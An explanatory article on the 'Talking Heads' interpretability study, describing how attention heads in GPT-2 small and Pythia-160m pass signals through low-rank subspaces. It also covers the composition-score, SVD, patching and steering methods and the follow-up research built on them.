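# The "Talking Heads" study of how transformer layers pass information to each other

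## What the study asked, and how attention heads work together

*Talking Heads* is a 2024 paper on how the layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, pass information to one another. Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Carsten Eickhoff of the University of Tübingen wrote it. Working mainly with GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they found that components in different layers pass information through a small number of directions in the model's internal state. They located some of these directions by inspecting the model's weights, without running it. The same directions help explain why the model often fails to recall the right item from a list.

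The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its parts. Pavlick leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab at Brown, which compares how people and language models handle language and reasoning. The authors posted a first version in June 2024, presented the paper at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and last revised it in May 2025. They also released their code. The first abstract of *Talking Heads* described the mechanism in general terms. The later abstract adds that the mechanism occurs in two models (the second is Pythia-160m, an open model of similar size) and that a three-dimensional space indexes the items of a list. The paper is unrelated to *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), which proposed a change to the transformer architecture.

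### The residual stream and the attention head

GPT-2 small splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Twelve layers then update it in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts take their input from the residual stream and add their results back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

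*Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Pavlick (2024), compares the stream at each position to a register, a slot of computer memory that can hold anything. In the slides' schematic example, the model is completing "Cats like to drink". Translating the vector at the last position into words gives "the" and "a" in the early layers, then a list of drinks with "water" at the top, and finally "milk". The vector at the position of "drink" may therefore soon stop representing that word.

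In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream only accumulates sums, so whatever an early layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it. Layer 3 can therefore affect layer 9 directly. They also expected many signals to share the same space, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

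The attention part of each GPT-2 small layer consists of 12 attention heads that operate in parallel, which makes 144 heads in all. Researchers refer to them by layer and number, counting from zero, so that 8.10 is head 10 of layer 8. Two matrices describe what a head does. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") decides which tokens the head attends to. For a position i and any position j up to and including i, the head computes

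score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · QK · xⱼ

where x is the residual-stream vector at that position, after a rescaling step. A function called softmax converts the scores for position i into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. To say that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token has a large weight. The OV matrix (for "output" and "value") decides what the head copies from the tokens it attends to and where in the stream it writes the result:

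output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

Both matrices are 768 by 768, but each is the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 64, the size of a head in GPT-2 small, so its rank is at most 64. The OV matrix can therefore read from at most 64 independent directions of the stream and write to at most 64. Two heads may use overlapping directions, or entirely separate ones, in which case they never interact. Elhage and colleagues also stressed that the two matrices do separable jobs. When the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the stream, so ordinary matrix algebra is enough to analyze much of what the head can do.

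### Three kinds of composition

Interpretability researchers call it composition when a later attention head uses an earlier head's output. Composition takes three forms, depending on whether that output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. *Talking Heads* includes an example of each in GPT-2 small.

In query composition, the earlier head writes to the position the later head attends from, which changes where the later head attends. The study's example is the link from the inhibition heads, such as 8.10, to the mover head 9.9. A mover head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. An inhibition head adds a vector that makes the mover head attend less to certain tokens, which makes those tokens less likely as the next word.

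In key composition, the earlier head marks the tokens that the later head might attend to. For example, head 4.11 does this for head 5.5. Head 4.11 is a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one just before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream. Head 5.5 is an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Suppose the text contains A B and later A again. Head 4.11 marks the position of B as coming after A. At the second A, the query of head 5.5 matches that mark, so the head attends to B, and B becomes a good guess for the next token.

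In value composition, an earlier head's output changes what information a later head copies from the tokens it attends to, but not which tokens it attends to. For example, head 3.0, a duplicate token head, attends from a repeated word to its first occurrence and marks the repetition in the residual stream. Inhibition head 7.9 later moves that mark to another position. Elhage and colleagues remarked that two heads joined this way act much like a single "virtual" head.

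Because layers only add to the stream, multiplying the OV matrix of an early head by the QK or OV matrix of a later one shows how strongly the later head responds to the early head's output. The composition score summarises that product as a single number computed from the weights. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, only key composition was substantial, and it came from one head in the first layer. The best-studied example of composition in GPT-2 small involves all three forms.

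### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved by choosing the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, on its own prompts. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues compared the two names only with each other, not with the rest of the vocabulary.

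To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed a technique called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced what one head passes to a chosen receiver with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They then recomputed the rest of the model. If the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank, the connection mattered for the task. They worked backwards from the model's output and found a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for one behaviour) of 26 heads in seven classes. Its main route has three steps, which follow in the order the model computes them.

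At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal into the stream. Two induction heads produce a similar signal less directly, using the output of previous-token heads. The signal is mostly about position, so it is closer to a pointer ("this word also stands at position two") than to a copy of the name. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit gap shrank by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place produced less than 8% of that drop.

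The four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the final word "to". They attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and carry the signal from there to the end of the sentence through value composition. The signal then enters the queries of the mover heads through query composition and lowers their attention to the first "John". The inhibition heads also transmit the identity of the repeated name, though Wang and colleagues found that position has the larger effect.

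Three mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, copy a name from the sentence to the final position. They attend from that position to the names, and with "John" suppressed, most of their attention to names goes to "Mary". They then add a vector to the stream that raises the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues also tested the copying using the heads' OV matrices. When they fed in a name, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

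If the model relies on duplication, mentioning Mary twice should cause it to make more errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The share of cases in which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra mention was of John instead, the share was 0.4%.

However, the circuit does not include everything the model uses for the task. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the original logit gap. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three mover heads, the model's gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs largely unexamined, although the model cannot do the task without them.

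### A mechanism that serves more than one task

The chain from detection to inhibition to copying is also longer than the task requires. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of IOI and found that a single layer with two heads solved it perfectly. The test was narrow, with six names and 60 possible sequences, all of which the model saw in training. Still, it suggests that the demands of IOI alone don't explain GPT-2 small's longer circuit. Adhikari attributes the extra complexity to the pressure of learning many tasks at once. If so, one would expect parts of the circuit to appear in other tasks.

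There was already evidence that they do. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick first reproduced the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium. They then gave the model a second task, Colored Objects, in which a prompt describes, for instance, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. By their count, 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) were the same in both tasks, although they caution that this kind of overlap is hard to quantify. Both tasks used duplicate detection and copying. The main difference was in the middle step, where Colored Objects relied on heads that point the mover heads towards the right item, instead of heads that steer them away from the wrong one.

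The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one, so it did not help. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so that all four behaved as they do on IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. They presented this as a proof of concept. It shows that the mover heads respond to a clean inhibition signal on a quite different kind of prompt, but not that the model could produce that signal on its own.

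### What remained unclear

By 2024, Elhage and colleagues had proposed that transformer components send different information through different subspaces of the residual stream, but they had worked out the details only in toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Circuit studies had shown by intervention that certain heads interact in a real language model. Path patching, however, replaces everything one head passes to another, so it can show that head 8.10 changes what head 9.9 attends to, but not which of the 64 directions available to head 8.10 carry the information. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that, for lack of time, they had not checked in the weights whether the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions. They also had not investigated how the induction heads produce their position signal.

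*Talking Heads* notes in its abstract that features pass from early layers to later ones, but that how the model represents and routes them "is not well understood". The authors asked whether the signal between two heads occupies a few identifiable directions, and whether the weights of a trained model are enough to find them. The IOI circuit was a suitable test because earlier work had already established which heads should be connected, so the authors could check a method that read connections off the weights against those results.

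## Finding a communication channel in the weights

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick searched the weights for three known connections between attention heads: from the inhibition heads to the queries of mover head 9.9, from head 4.11 to the keys of head 5.5, and from head 3.0 to the values of head 7.9.

### The composition score

They began with the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced. For an earlier head with matrix W₁ and a later head with matrix W₂, it is

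CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix. W₂ is the later head's QK matrix for query composition, the transpose of that QK matrix for key composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition. The formula treats residual-stream vectors as rows, as the study's code does, so the earlier head's matrix comes first. The numerator is large when the later head responds strongly to the directions the earlier head writes. The denominator removes the effect of the two matrices' overall size, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

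The score had worked on toy models, but in GPT-2 small the results were "largely noisy and uninterpretable". Pairs of heads that interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. One likely reason is that a head can write in 64 directions and the score combines them all. If a head uses only one or two of those directions to send information to a particular later head, the others dilute the score.

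### Splitting a head into components

The authors' remedy was to break each head's matrix into pieces with the singular value decomposition (SVD) and to score the pieces one at a time. The SVD rewrites a matrix as a sum:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

For an OV matrix, each term is a component that reads one direction of the stream (uᵢ) and writes one direction (vᵢ), with a strength sᵢ called the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components, numbered from zero in order of decreasing strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6.

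Substituting sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ for W₁ in the formula gives the score of a single component. The strength sᵢ cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a weak component can score as highly as a strong one. The squared score of the whole head is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their squared strengths. Scoring the components separately shows whether the head's score comes from one component or many.

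Suppose the earlier head has 64 components of strength 1, and the later head reads, with strength 1, only the direction that component 5 writes. Multiplying the matrices leaves only component 5's contribution, so the numerator is 1. The earlier head's matrix has norm √64 = 8 and the later head's has norm 1, so the whole-head score is 1/8, or 0.125. Scored separately, component 5 gets 1 and the other 63 get 0.

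Richard Zhe Wang, who was not involved in the IOI study, calculated the scores expected by chance in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). If one of the two matrices pointed in random directions, the squared score would average exactly 1/768 in a stream of 768 dimensions, so a typical (root mean square) score would be about 0.036. The 0.125 in the example is more than three times as high and would stand out among random matrices. But in GPT-2 small, Wang found that 61% of head pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance for query composition and 27% at least two below, compared with about 2% on each side in a model with random weights. A connection that matters for one task therefore has to stand out from many other overlaps that training also produced, which may be why the whole-head scores looked like noise.

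### Clear channels for queries and values, but not for keys

"Talking Heads" (2024) split the heads into components, which made the connections from the inhibition heads to mover head 9.9 much easier to see. Component 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average component of head 8.6, and well above head 8.6 as a whole. Each of the other three inhibition heads also had a single dominant component.

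Duplicate token head 3.0 had two such components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which scored far higher than the rest against component 7.9.6 of an inhibition head. "Talking Heads" also reports a test on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats. The two directions separated the repeated tokens from the new ones quite well, as expected if the channel carries information about duplication. None of these components is the strongest in its head, so a search of only each head's strongest component would have missed them.

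For key composition, no component of previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its connection to induction head 5.5, although the two heads do interact. The amount of information involved may explain the difference. An inhibition head in the IOI task mainly has to indicate which of two positions to avoid, and one direction is enough for that. Head 4.11 has to indicate which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions, so no single component would dominate.

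### Searching for connections from the weights alone

Component scores can also reveal connections between heads that nobody has yet identified. An appendix to *Talking Heads* starts from component 7.9.6 and calculates how strongly each earlier head writes to it and each later head reads from it. Many heads of the IOI circuit stood out, more clearly than in the whole-head scores. The paper relies on visual inspection for this result, so it is hard to say how many false leads the method would produce in a model whose circuits were unknown. The method also required knowing in advance that 7.9 was an inhibition head, and the paper lists this reliance on earlier research among its limitations.

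"Talking Heads" then searched for unknown influences on mover head 9.9. For each head before layer 9, it took the component with the highest score against 9.9's QK matrix. Heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3 scored highly, though earlier circuit research had not linked them to copying. Component 8.3.0 had the highest score, ahead of every inhibition head.

Finding out what head 8.3 does required running the model. On web text, the head often attended to earlier words that could plausibly come next. It scored 0% on a test of whether a head copies the token it attends to, compared with 100% for 9.9, so it was not a mover head. It did not seem to be an inhibition head either, because removing 8.3.0 barely changed which name 9.9 attended to in IOI sentences. "Talking Heads" then tested the head on 84 purpose-built pairs of short texts in which a verb either suited an earlier noun or did not. For example,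 "I see the pork" was followed by "I am eating" or by "I am drinking". Head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb and about 5% to nouns that did not.

The evidence that head 8.3 guides the mover head, 9.9, is weaker. Adding a large multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 attended to from only 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples. Phrases of several words may partly explain why the effect was small. In "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", but 9.9 would have to start at "the" to copy the whole phrase. Still, 8.3.0 had the highest score in the whole search and only a small effect on 9.9. A high score means that a later head can read a signal, but the signal may still matter little on ordinary text.

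### Other ways to measure a connection

Later researchers returned to whole heads and tried to fix the noise in other ways. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to directions with large singular values. They also found that it changes substantially when researchers preprocess the weights to simplify them. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength altogether. It compares the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head can write to with the 64-dimensional subspace that the later head's queries, keys or values read from:

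PK = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already used. The kernel ranges from 0, when the subspaces are at right angles to each other, to 64, when they are identical. If the subspaces share some dimensions and are otherwise at right angles, the kernel equals the number of shared dimensions.

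In GPT-2 small, the 20 highest projection-kernel scores for queries included connections from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6 and to two backup mover heads. For keys, they included connections from two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 5.6, to induction heads, a type of connection the component method had missed. However, the top 20 for values did not include a link that the component method had found, from the duplicate token head to the inhibition heads. The kernel also gives one number for the entire overlap, so it cannot identify the one or two directions that carry a signal.

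Wang kept the original whole-head score but compared each head pair with other pairs that have the same type of composition and are the same number of layers apart. Comparing scores with chance was not selective enough, because nearly half of all head pairs in GPT-2 small score significantly above it. A statistical procedure that keeps the expected share of false positives at or below 5% then selected 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections as unusually high-scoring. Head 4.11 was the top-scoring key-composition writer into each of the five induction heads that Wang had identified, including 5.5.

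Wang's result is consistent with the null result in the 2024 study, because the two address different questions. The 2024 study tested whether one component of head 4.11 dominates its connection to head 5.5, while Wang's result shows which earlier head, taken as a whole, writes most strongly to 5.5's keys. Together with the projection-kernel result, it supports the idea that the connection exists but is spread over many directions.

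Wang then used the selected connections to sort the heads into groups. One group had 30 heads, including all five induction heads. To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can predict the second half only by copying from the first, so its improvement from the first half to the second measures how well it copies. Freezing the output of all 30 heads at its average value removed 94.7% of that improvement. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and freezing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, typically removed 1.9%. Wang had therefore used the weights to find heads that contribute to copying but that a search for typical induction behaviour had missed.

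Freezing 4.11 alone removed only 1.9% of the improvement, so even a top-scoring connection can be dispensable when other heads do similar work. The group result also held in GPT-2 medium, but in GPT-Neo-125M, another small model, random sets matched by layer did almost as much damage as the group. Wang stresses that the map shows connections the weights allow, which the model may not use on a given input.

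Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, studied the connections a model uses as it processes a prompt. Their method, UNPACK, runs the model once and traces the prediction backwards, dividing the credit for it among earlier components and recording whether each contribution arrived through queries, keys or values. On 100 IOI prompts, it found previous-token heads among the contributors to the induction heads' keys 98% of the time, with a median rank of third among earlier heads. So the connection is active on these prompts, even though no single component stands out in the weights. However, credit does not measure causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even those that did not contain the task.

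### Why singular vectors might match features

The component method also assumes that each singular vector corresponds to something the model uses, which the study did not test directly. This is not obvious, because the SVD by definition produces directions at right angles to each other, and the model's features (properties of the input that it represents as directions) need not be at right angles. If the model has more features than dimensions, they cannot all be.

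In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when this alignment occurs. They trained a toy network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then added a head and trained it to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The head's QK matrix developed a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two chosen features. Those features also moved to right angles with all the others, which reduced interference. In a larger version with 20 pairs of chosen features, all of them lined up with singular vectors.

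They also proved a version of this result. Suppose a head should attend exactly when feature x is in the query token and feature y is in the key token. Under their assumptions about training, the best QK matrix has only one component:

QK ∝ (Σₓ⁻¹ x)(Σᵧ⁻¹ y)ᵀ

Here Σₓ and Σᵧ are matrices that describe how the features of the query and key tokens are spread across the available directions. If the spread is perfectly even, both matrices only rescale the vectors, so the singular vectors point exactly along the features x and y. An uneven spread tilts the singular vectors away from those features.

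A second theorem limits the tilt, but only when the spread is nearly even. It requires a measure of unevenness to be below 0.5, and Franco and colleagues estimated values between 10 and 55 for GPT-2, so the theorem doesn't apply to that model. In simulations with unevenness near the top of that range, however, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

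Nobody can directly observe the features in real models, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, a few components should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In the IOI heads of Pythia-160m, one to four components were typically enough. This pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random. The largest contributions often came from components with small singular values, which fits the finding that a component as far down the list as 7.9.6 can carry an important signal.

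This supports the 2024 study only indirectly, because the theory is about QK matrices, whereas the inhibition and duplicate-token components come from OV matrices. The theory might explain why mover head 9.9 reads along particular directions, but it does not explain why a single component of an inhibition head would write along one of them.

### Models with rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream once, at the start. Many newer models use rotary position encoding instead, rotating each query and key vector by an angle that depends on the token's position and then comparing the two. The rotation comes between the two halves of the QK matrix, so the product changes with the distance between tokens and there is no single matrix to score. *Talking Heads* gives this as a limitation for query and key composition. It suggests scoring the query and key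 matrices separately, but does not test this.

Value composition does not have this problem, because it involves only OV matrices. In Pythia-160m, which uses rotary encoding, "Talking Heads" used path patching to find an inhibition head (6.6). A single component of that head, 6.6.2, carried most of its signal, and an induction head was strongly connected to this component through value composition.

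Yamagiwa and colleagues treated the query and key matrices separately and applied the projection kernel to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which uses rotary encoding. Wang objects to scoring the key matrix alone because it may contain directions that no query matches, which would count towards the score without affecting attention. For Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Wang instead multiplied the two matrices as if there were no rotation. The result is exact only for a query and key at the same position. Franco and colleagues found that singular vectors of this unrotated matrix could still match features in a toy model with rotary encoding. Features whose effect did not depend on position ended up in the dimensions that rotate most slowly, where ignoring the rotation causes the least error.

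In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) also left out the rotation when they applied the SVD to Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. They used a language model to describe what each singular vector responds to. In one head of Llama 3.2-1B, a component's query side responded to words about festivals and its key side to months, holidays and seasonal events. Setting that component's singular value to zero weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". They warn that automatic descriptions can sound plausible even for random directions, and that a singular vector may combine several meanings. The change in attention is therefore better evidence than the description.

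## Testing whether a channel controls what the model copies

A high composition score shows that a later head could read a signal, not that the model relies on it. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick therefore altered the channels from the inhibition heads to mover head 9.9 and measured what happened on IOI sentences. Their main measure was the inhibition score:

inhibition score = 9.9's attention to "Mary" − 9.9's attention to the first "John"

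The score lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if head 9.9 attends only to "Mary", −1 if it attends only to the first "John", and 0 if it attends equally to both. The unaltered model averages about 0.7.

### Removing components from the weights

In the first test, the authors deleted one component of an inhibition head. They applied the SVD to the head's OV matrix, set one singular value to zero and rebuilt the head's two thin matrices. The new matrices are U√S′ and √S′Vᵀ, where S′ is the edited diagonal matrix of singular values, and their product is the old OV matrix minus the deleted component. The authors then ran the model on IOI sentences again.

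Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the edit had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit left three other inhibition heads intact.

The reverse edit is more informative. Keeping only the top-scoring component of each inhibition head, 4 components out of 256, lowered the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head lowered it to 0.04. The components with the highest composition scores therefore matter much more than their singular values would suggest. Still, more than half of the effect disappeared, so the other 252 components also contribute.

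### Steering the mover head

The second test inserts a signal while the model processes 200 IOI prompts. In half of them the correct name comes first ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and in the other half the repeated name does ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). The test replaces the whole output of an inhibition head with a positive or negative multiple of one component's output direction. That direction comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on the prompt or on what the head was attending to.

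For component 8.10.1, a negative multiple raised the inhibition score when "John" came first but lowered it when "Mary" came first. A positive multiple did the opposite. The result makes sense if a negative multiple means "avoid the first name" and a positive one means "avoid the second". The direction can't stand for a particular name, because the same vector worked on prompts with different names. It also can't mean "avoid the repeated name", because a given multiple would then have moved the score the same way whichever name came first.

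Wang and colleagues had already found that the inhibition heads mainly transmit position. The steering test shows that the position signal works even when the inhibition head passes on nothing from the prompt. Information about which name is first must then reach head 9.9 another way, presumably through the keys at the two names.

The channel from duplicate token head 3.0 has two dimensions, the output directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. "Talking Heads" added vectors to the residual stream at "Mary" or at the first "John", just before the inhibition heads. Moving diagonally across the plane of these two directions added or removed the signal that a name is repeated, and changed which name head 9.9 favored.

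For comparison, the authors steered with randomly chosen heads and with components outside the channels. Neither gave the same control over the two names. Component 8.3.0 didn't either, despite its high composition score.

### From attention to the answer

A shift in the mover head's attention need not change the model's answer. To test whether it does, "Talking Heads" used pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. The model ran on one prompt with the inhibition channel's values patched in from the other. If the channel carries position, the model should lean towards "John".

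They scored the result with two measures from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) compares the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" before and after the patch:

FLDD = 1 − (gap after the patch / gap before the patch)

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch did not change the model's preference for "Mary", 100% means that the preference vanished, and more than 100% means that it reversed. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts "John".

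| Patched part of GPT-2 small | Average FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition channel (*Talking Heads*) | 97.5% | 35% |
| Entire layer-8 MLP (Makelov and colleagues) | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the layer-8 MLP (same source) | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream (same source) | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream (same source) | 140.7% | 74.8% |

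In the IOI data of Makelov and colleagues, the unpatched gap averages about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of "Mary". An FLDD of 97.5% brings the odds close to even on average. But an average gap near zero can include both sentences where the preference reversed and sentences where it only shrank. The answer flipped in just over a third of cases. One possible reason it didn't flip more often is that the inhibition heads also transmit the identity of the repeated name. Both prompts in a pair repeat the same name, so the patch leaves that information in place, and it still favours "Mary".

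*Talking Heads* compares its result with two of the other rows. The baseline, −8% and 0%, is easy to beat because it comes from patching an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit. The 111.5% direction is the gradient of the mover heads' attention, the direction in the residual stream that shifts their attention between the two names most efficiently, although the paper describes it as directly optimised for the task. A direction that Makelov and colleagues trained on the model's answers did considerably better. The channel from the weights therefore scores fairly close to the gradient direction but well below the best single direction known.

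### Can patching create a mechanism?

Makelov and colleagues introduced these comparisons to support a general objection to subspace patching. They argued that patching a direction can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. This requires the direction to combine a "disconnected" part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" part, which could affect the output but barely varies between prompts. Because the prompts differ along the disconnected part, patching the direction also changes the dormant part, and this changes the answer.

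Their toy network shows the arithmetic. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the output equals the input, and only h₃ transmits it. Now run the network on 1, but patch in the hidden values for 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although it never touched h₃.

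The researchers found a similar case in the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Patching the entire layer did not help, but patching a single trained direction inside it gave an FLDD of 46.7%. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of that direction, the FLDD dropped to 13.5%. The gradient direction in the residual stream still had an FLDD of 106.5% after the same kind of correction. They therefore consider it a faithful representation of position and regard patches to the residual stream as less prone to the problem.

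Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a direction the network really uses can lie partly in dimensions that later weights ignore, so the test could reject sound explanations. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels are artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that transmits the input. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The dispute is therefore partly about whether those components are the right units for an explanation.

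Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% means the search in the MLP found nothing. They prefer interchange accuracy to the FLDD because the FLDD can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend the FLDD by arguing that several components often share a job. Patching one of them may remove half of the model's preference without changing the answer, but patching three such components together would change it.

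The patching scores alone don't show that the model normally uses the inhibition channel, since a direction that relies on a dormant route can also have a sizeable FLDD. The weight edits are better evidence, because deleting a component would not lower the inhibition score if the model normally wrote nothing of consequence along it. *Talking Heads* also found that the activations along an inhibition component fall on opposite sides of zero depending on which name the model should avoid, so the direction isn't dormant. In addition, the components were chosen from the weights, not by searching for directions that changed the answer.

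Wu and colleagues trained a direction for each head in layer 8 separately, and patching a single head's direction never flipped the answer. Patching heads 8.6 and 8.10 together flipped it less than 20% of the time. In the steering test, a single head was enough to redirect head 9.9, but that test measured attention, not answers. Steering can also use a larger multiple than the head would normally write, whereas a patch uses values from another prompt. In ordinary operation, the position signal seems to depend on many heads acting together.

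### Ordinary text and a second model

*Talking Heads* found that the inhibition heads are also active outside sentences about two names. On web text, they were most active in lists and in other places where the next word should not repeat an earlier one. In a passage such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend from the end of the list to the items already mentioned. This evidence comes from examples of strong attention, without interventions, so it shows where the heads are active but not how much they affect the predictions.

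In Pythia-160m, the inhibition component 6.6.2 signals to mover head 9.5. Pythia's developers released 144 checkpoints, copies of the model saved every 1,000 training steps, which "Talking Heads" used to follow the channel as it formed. At each checkpoint, the study projected the model's activations onto the final version of 6.6.2 and measured how often two prompts that differ only in name order fell into opposite clusters.

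"Talking Heads" also edits training checkpoints of Pythia-160m. Adding component 6.6.2 from the final checkpoint to the inhibition head of an earlier one strengthened the inhibition signal, and subtracting it weakened the signal. This suggests that the rest of the earlier model could already use the signal to some extent before head 6.6 had fully learned to write it. However, the test covers one component in one model, and the paper identifies only one inhibition head in Pythia-160m, compared with four in GPT-2 small.

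### Tracing signals on individual prompts

The composition score is the same for every input, so it can't show which components a head uses on a given prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024) studied this in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They took cases where a head gives more than half of its attention to one token, and split the attention score into contributions from the 64 components of the head's QK matrix. Many of these contributions cancel out. After discarding the largest set of contributions that summed to zero or less, they usually had 20 or fewer components left, and often just two or three. They then checked which earlier heads had written along the directions of those components.

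This filter made the links in the IOI circuit much clearer. Many earlier heads had seemed to influence head 9.9, but after filtering, head 8.6 stood out, followed by 7.3 and 7.9. To test the traced connections, Franco and Crovella either removed the signal on a connection or added a second copy. In almost every case, removing the signal made the model worse at IOI and adding a copy made it better, even though these edits barely changed the residual-stream vector.

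They also contrasted their approach with *Talking Heads*, which selects one or two components by hand. In their traces, the relevant components depended on the input, and head 9.9 typically read through more than one or two of them. The results are compatible because the two studies decompose different matrices. A single direction written by an inhibition head can overlap with several of the directions that head 9.9 reads.

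Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, made the idea precise by looking for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. Softmax makes this problem hard to solve because each attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. Their poster on the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, explains that they used a linear substitute, the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others.

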